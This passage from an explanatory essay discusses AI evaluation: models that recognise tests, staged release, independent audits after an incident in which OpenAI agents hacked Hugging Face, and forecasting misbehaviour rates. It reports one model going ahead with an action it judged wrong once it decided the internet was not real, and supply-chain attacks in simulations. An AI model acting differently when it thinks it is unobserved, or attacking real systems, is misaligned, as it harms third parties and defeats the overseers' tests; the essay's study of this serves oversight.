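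A model that recognises a test can behave better or worse than it would in real use. Testers usually worry that it will behave better, but Mythos 5 behaved worse. It judged that an action would be wrong if the internet was real, then went ahead after deciding that it wasn't. The same may be true of some of the supply-chain attacks that GPT-6 Astra made in AISI's simulations. Testers therefore can't correct for awareness just by assuming that real behaviour will be worse.

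Models may also mistake real situations for tests after release. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, often because users were informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. An agent checking a network's security for a customer could similarly treat someone else's computer as part of an exercise. Testing for this requires scenarios in which the agent has good reason to think nothing is real and then finds evidence that something is.

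### Release in stages, and checks by outsiders

AI developers can release a model in stages, as carmakers can, and some have written this into their safety policies. Bengio and colleagues report that G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, lists gradual release among its safeguards for more dangerous models. They also report that Naver, a South Korean company, may let only authorised users access risky systems.

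A small first stage of release could have exposed the error in the calculator-hacking forecast. A release limited to 20,000 replies would contain about 0.3 cases at the predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but about seven at the real rate. If the forecast had been right, fewer than one in ten million such releases would have contained seven or more cases. The developer would have known almost at once that the forecast was wrong, and could have looked for the cause before letting more people use the model.

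A small release is much less informative about rare disasters, and its users may be more careful or technically skilled than later ones, because developers often choose early users for those qualities. Rates of misbehaviour can also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in use than it changed from that model to the next. They note that changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. Developers therefore have to keep measuring these rates after the first stage of release.

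Release in stages also works only if the developer can stop the release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, but a company that has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds) can't take back the copies people have downloaded.

The developer has an interest in a favourable result, so outsiders need to be able to check it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine its agents' actions. They published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May. The review therefore could not confirm how the behaviour had developed over the previous two months.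 Anthropic said in July that it was discussing a broader arrangement that would give METR all the transcripts of Anthropic's incidents and some access to the models.

Outsiders can also make their own forecasts. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. On average, the resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When two models were compared, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified the one that would misbehave less often 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough for an outside evaluator to decide where to look more closely, but not to approve a model. For better forecasts, evaluators would need recent conversations, which the companies hold.
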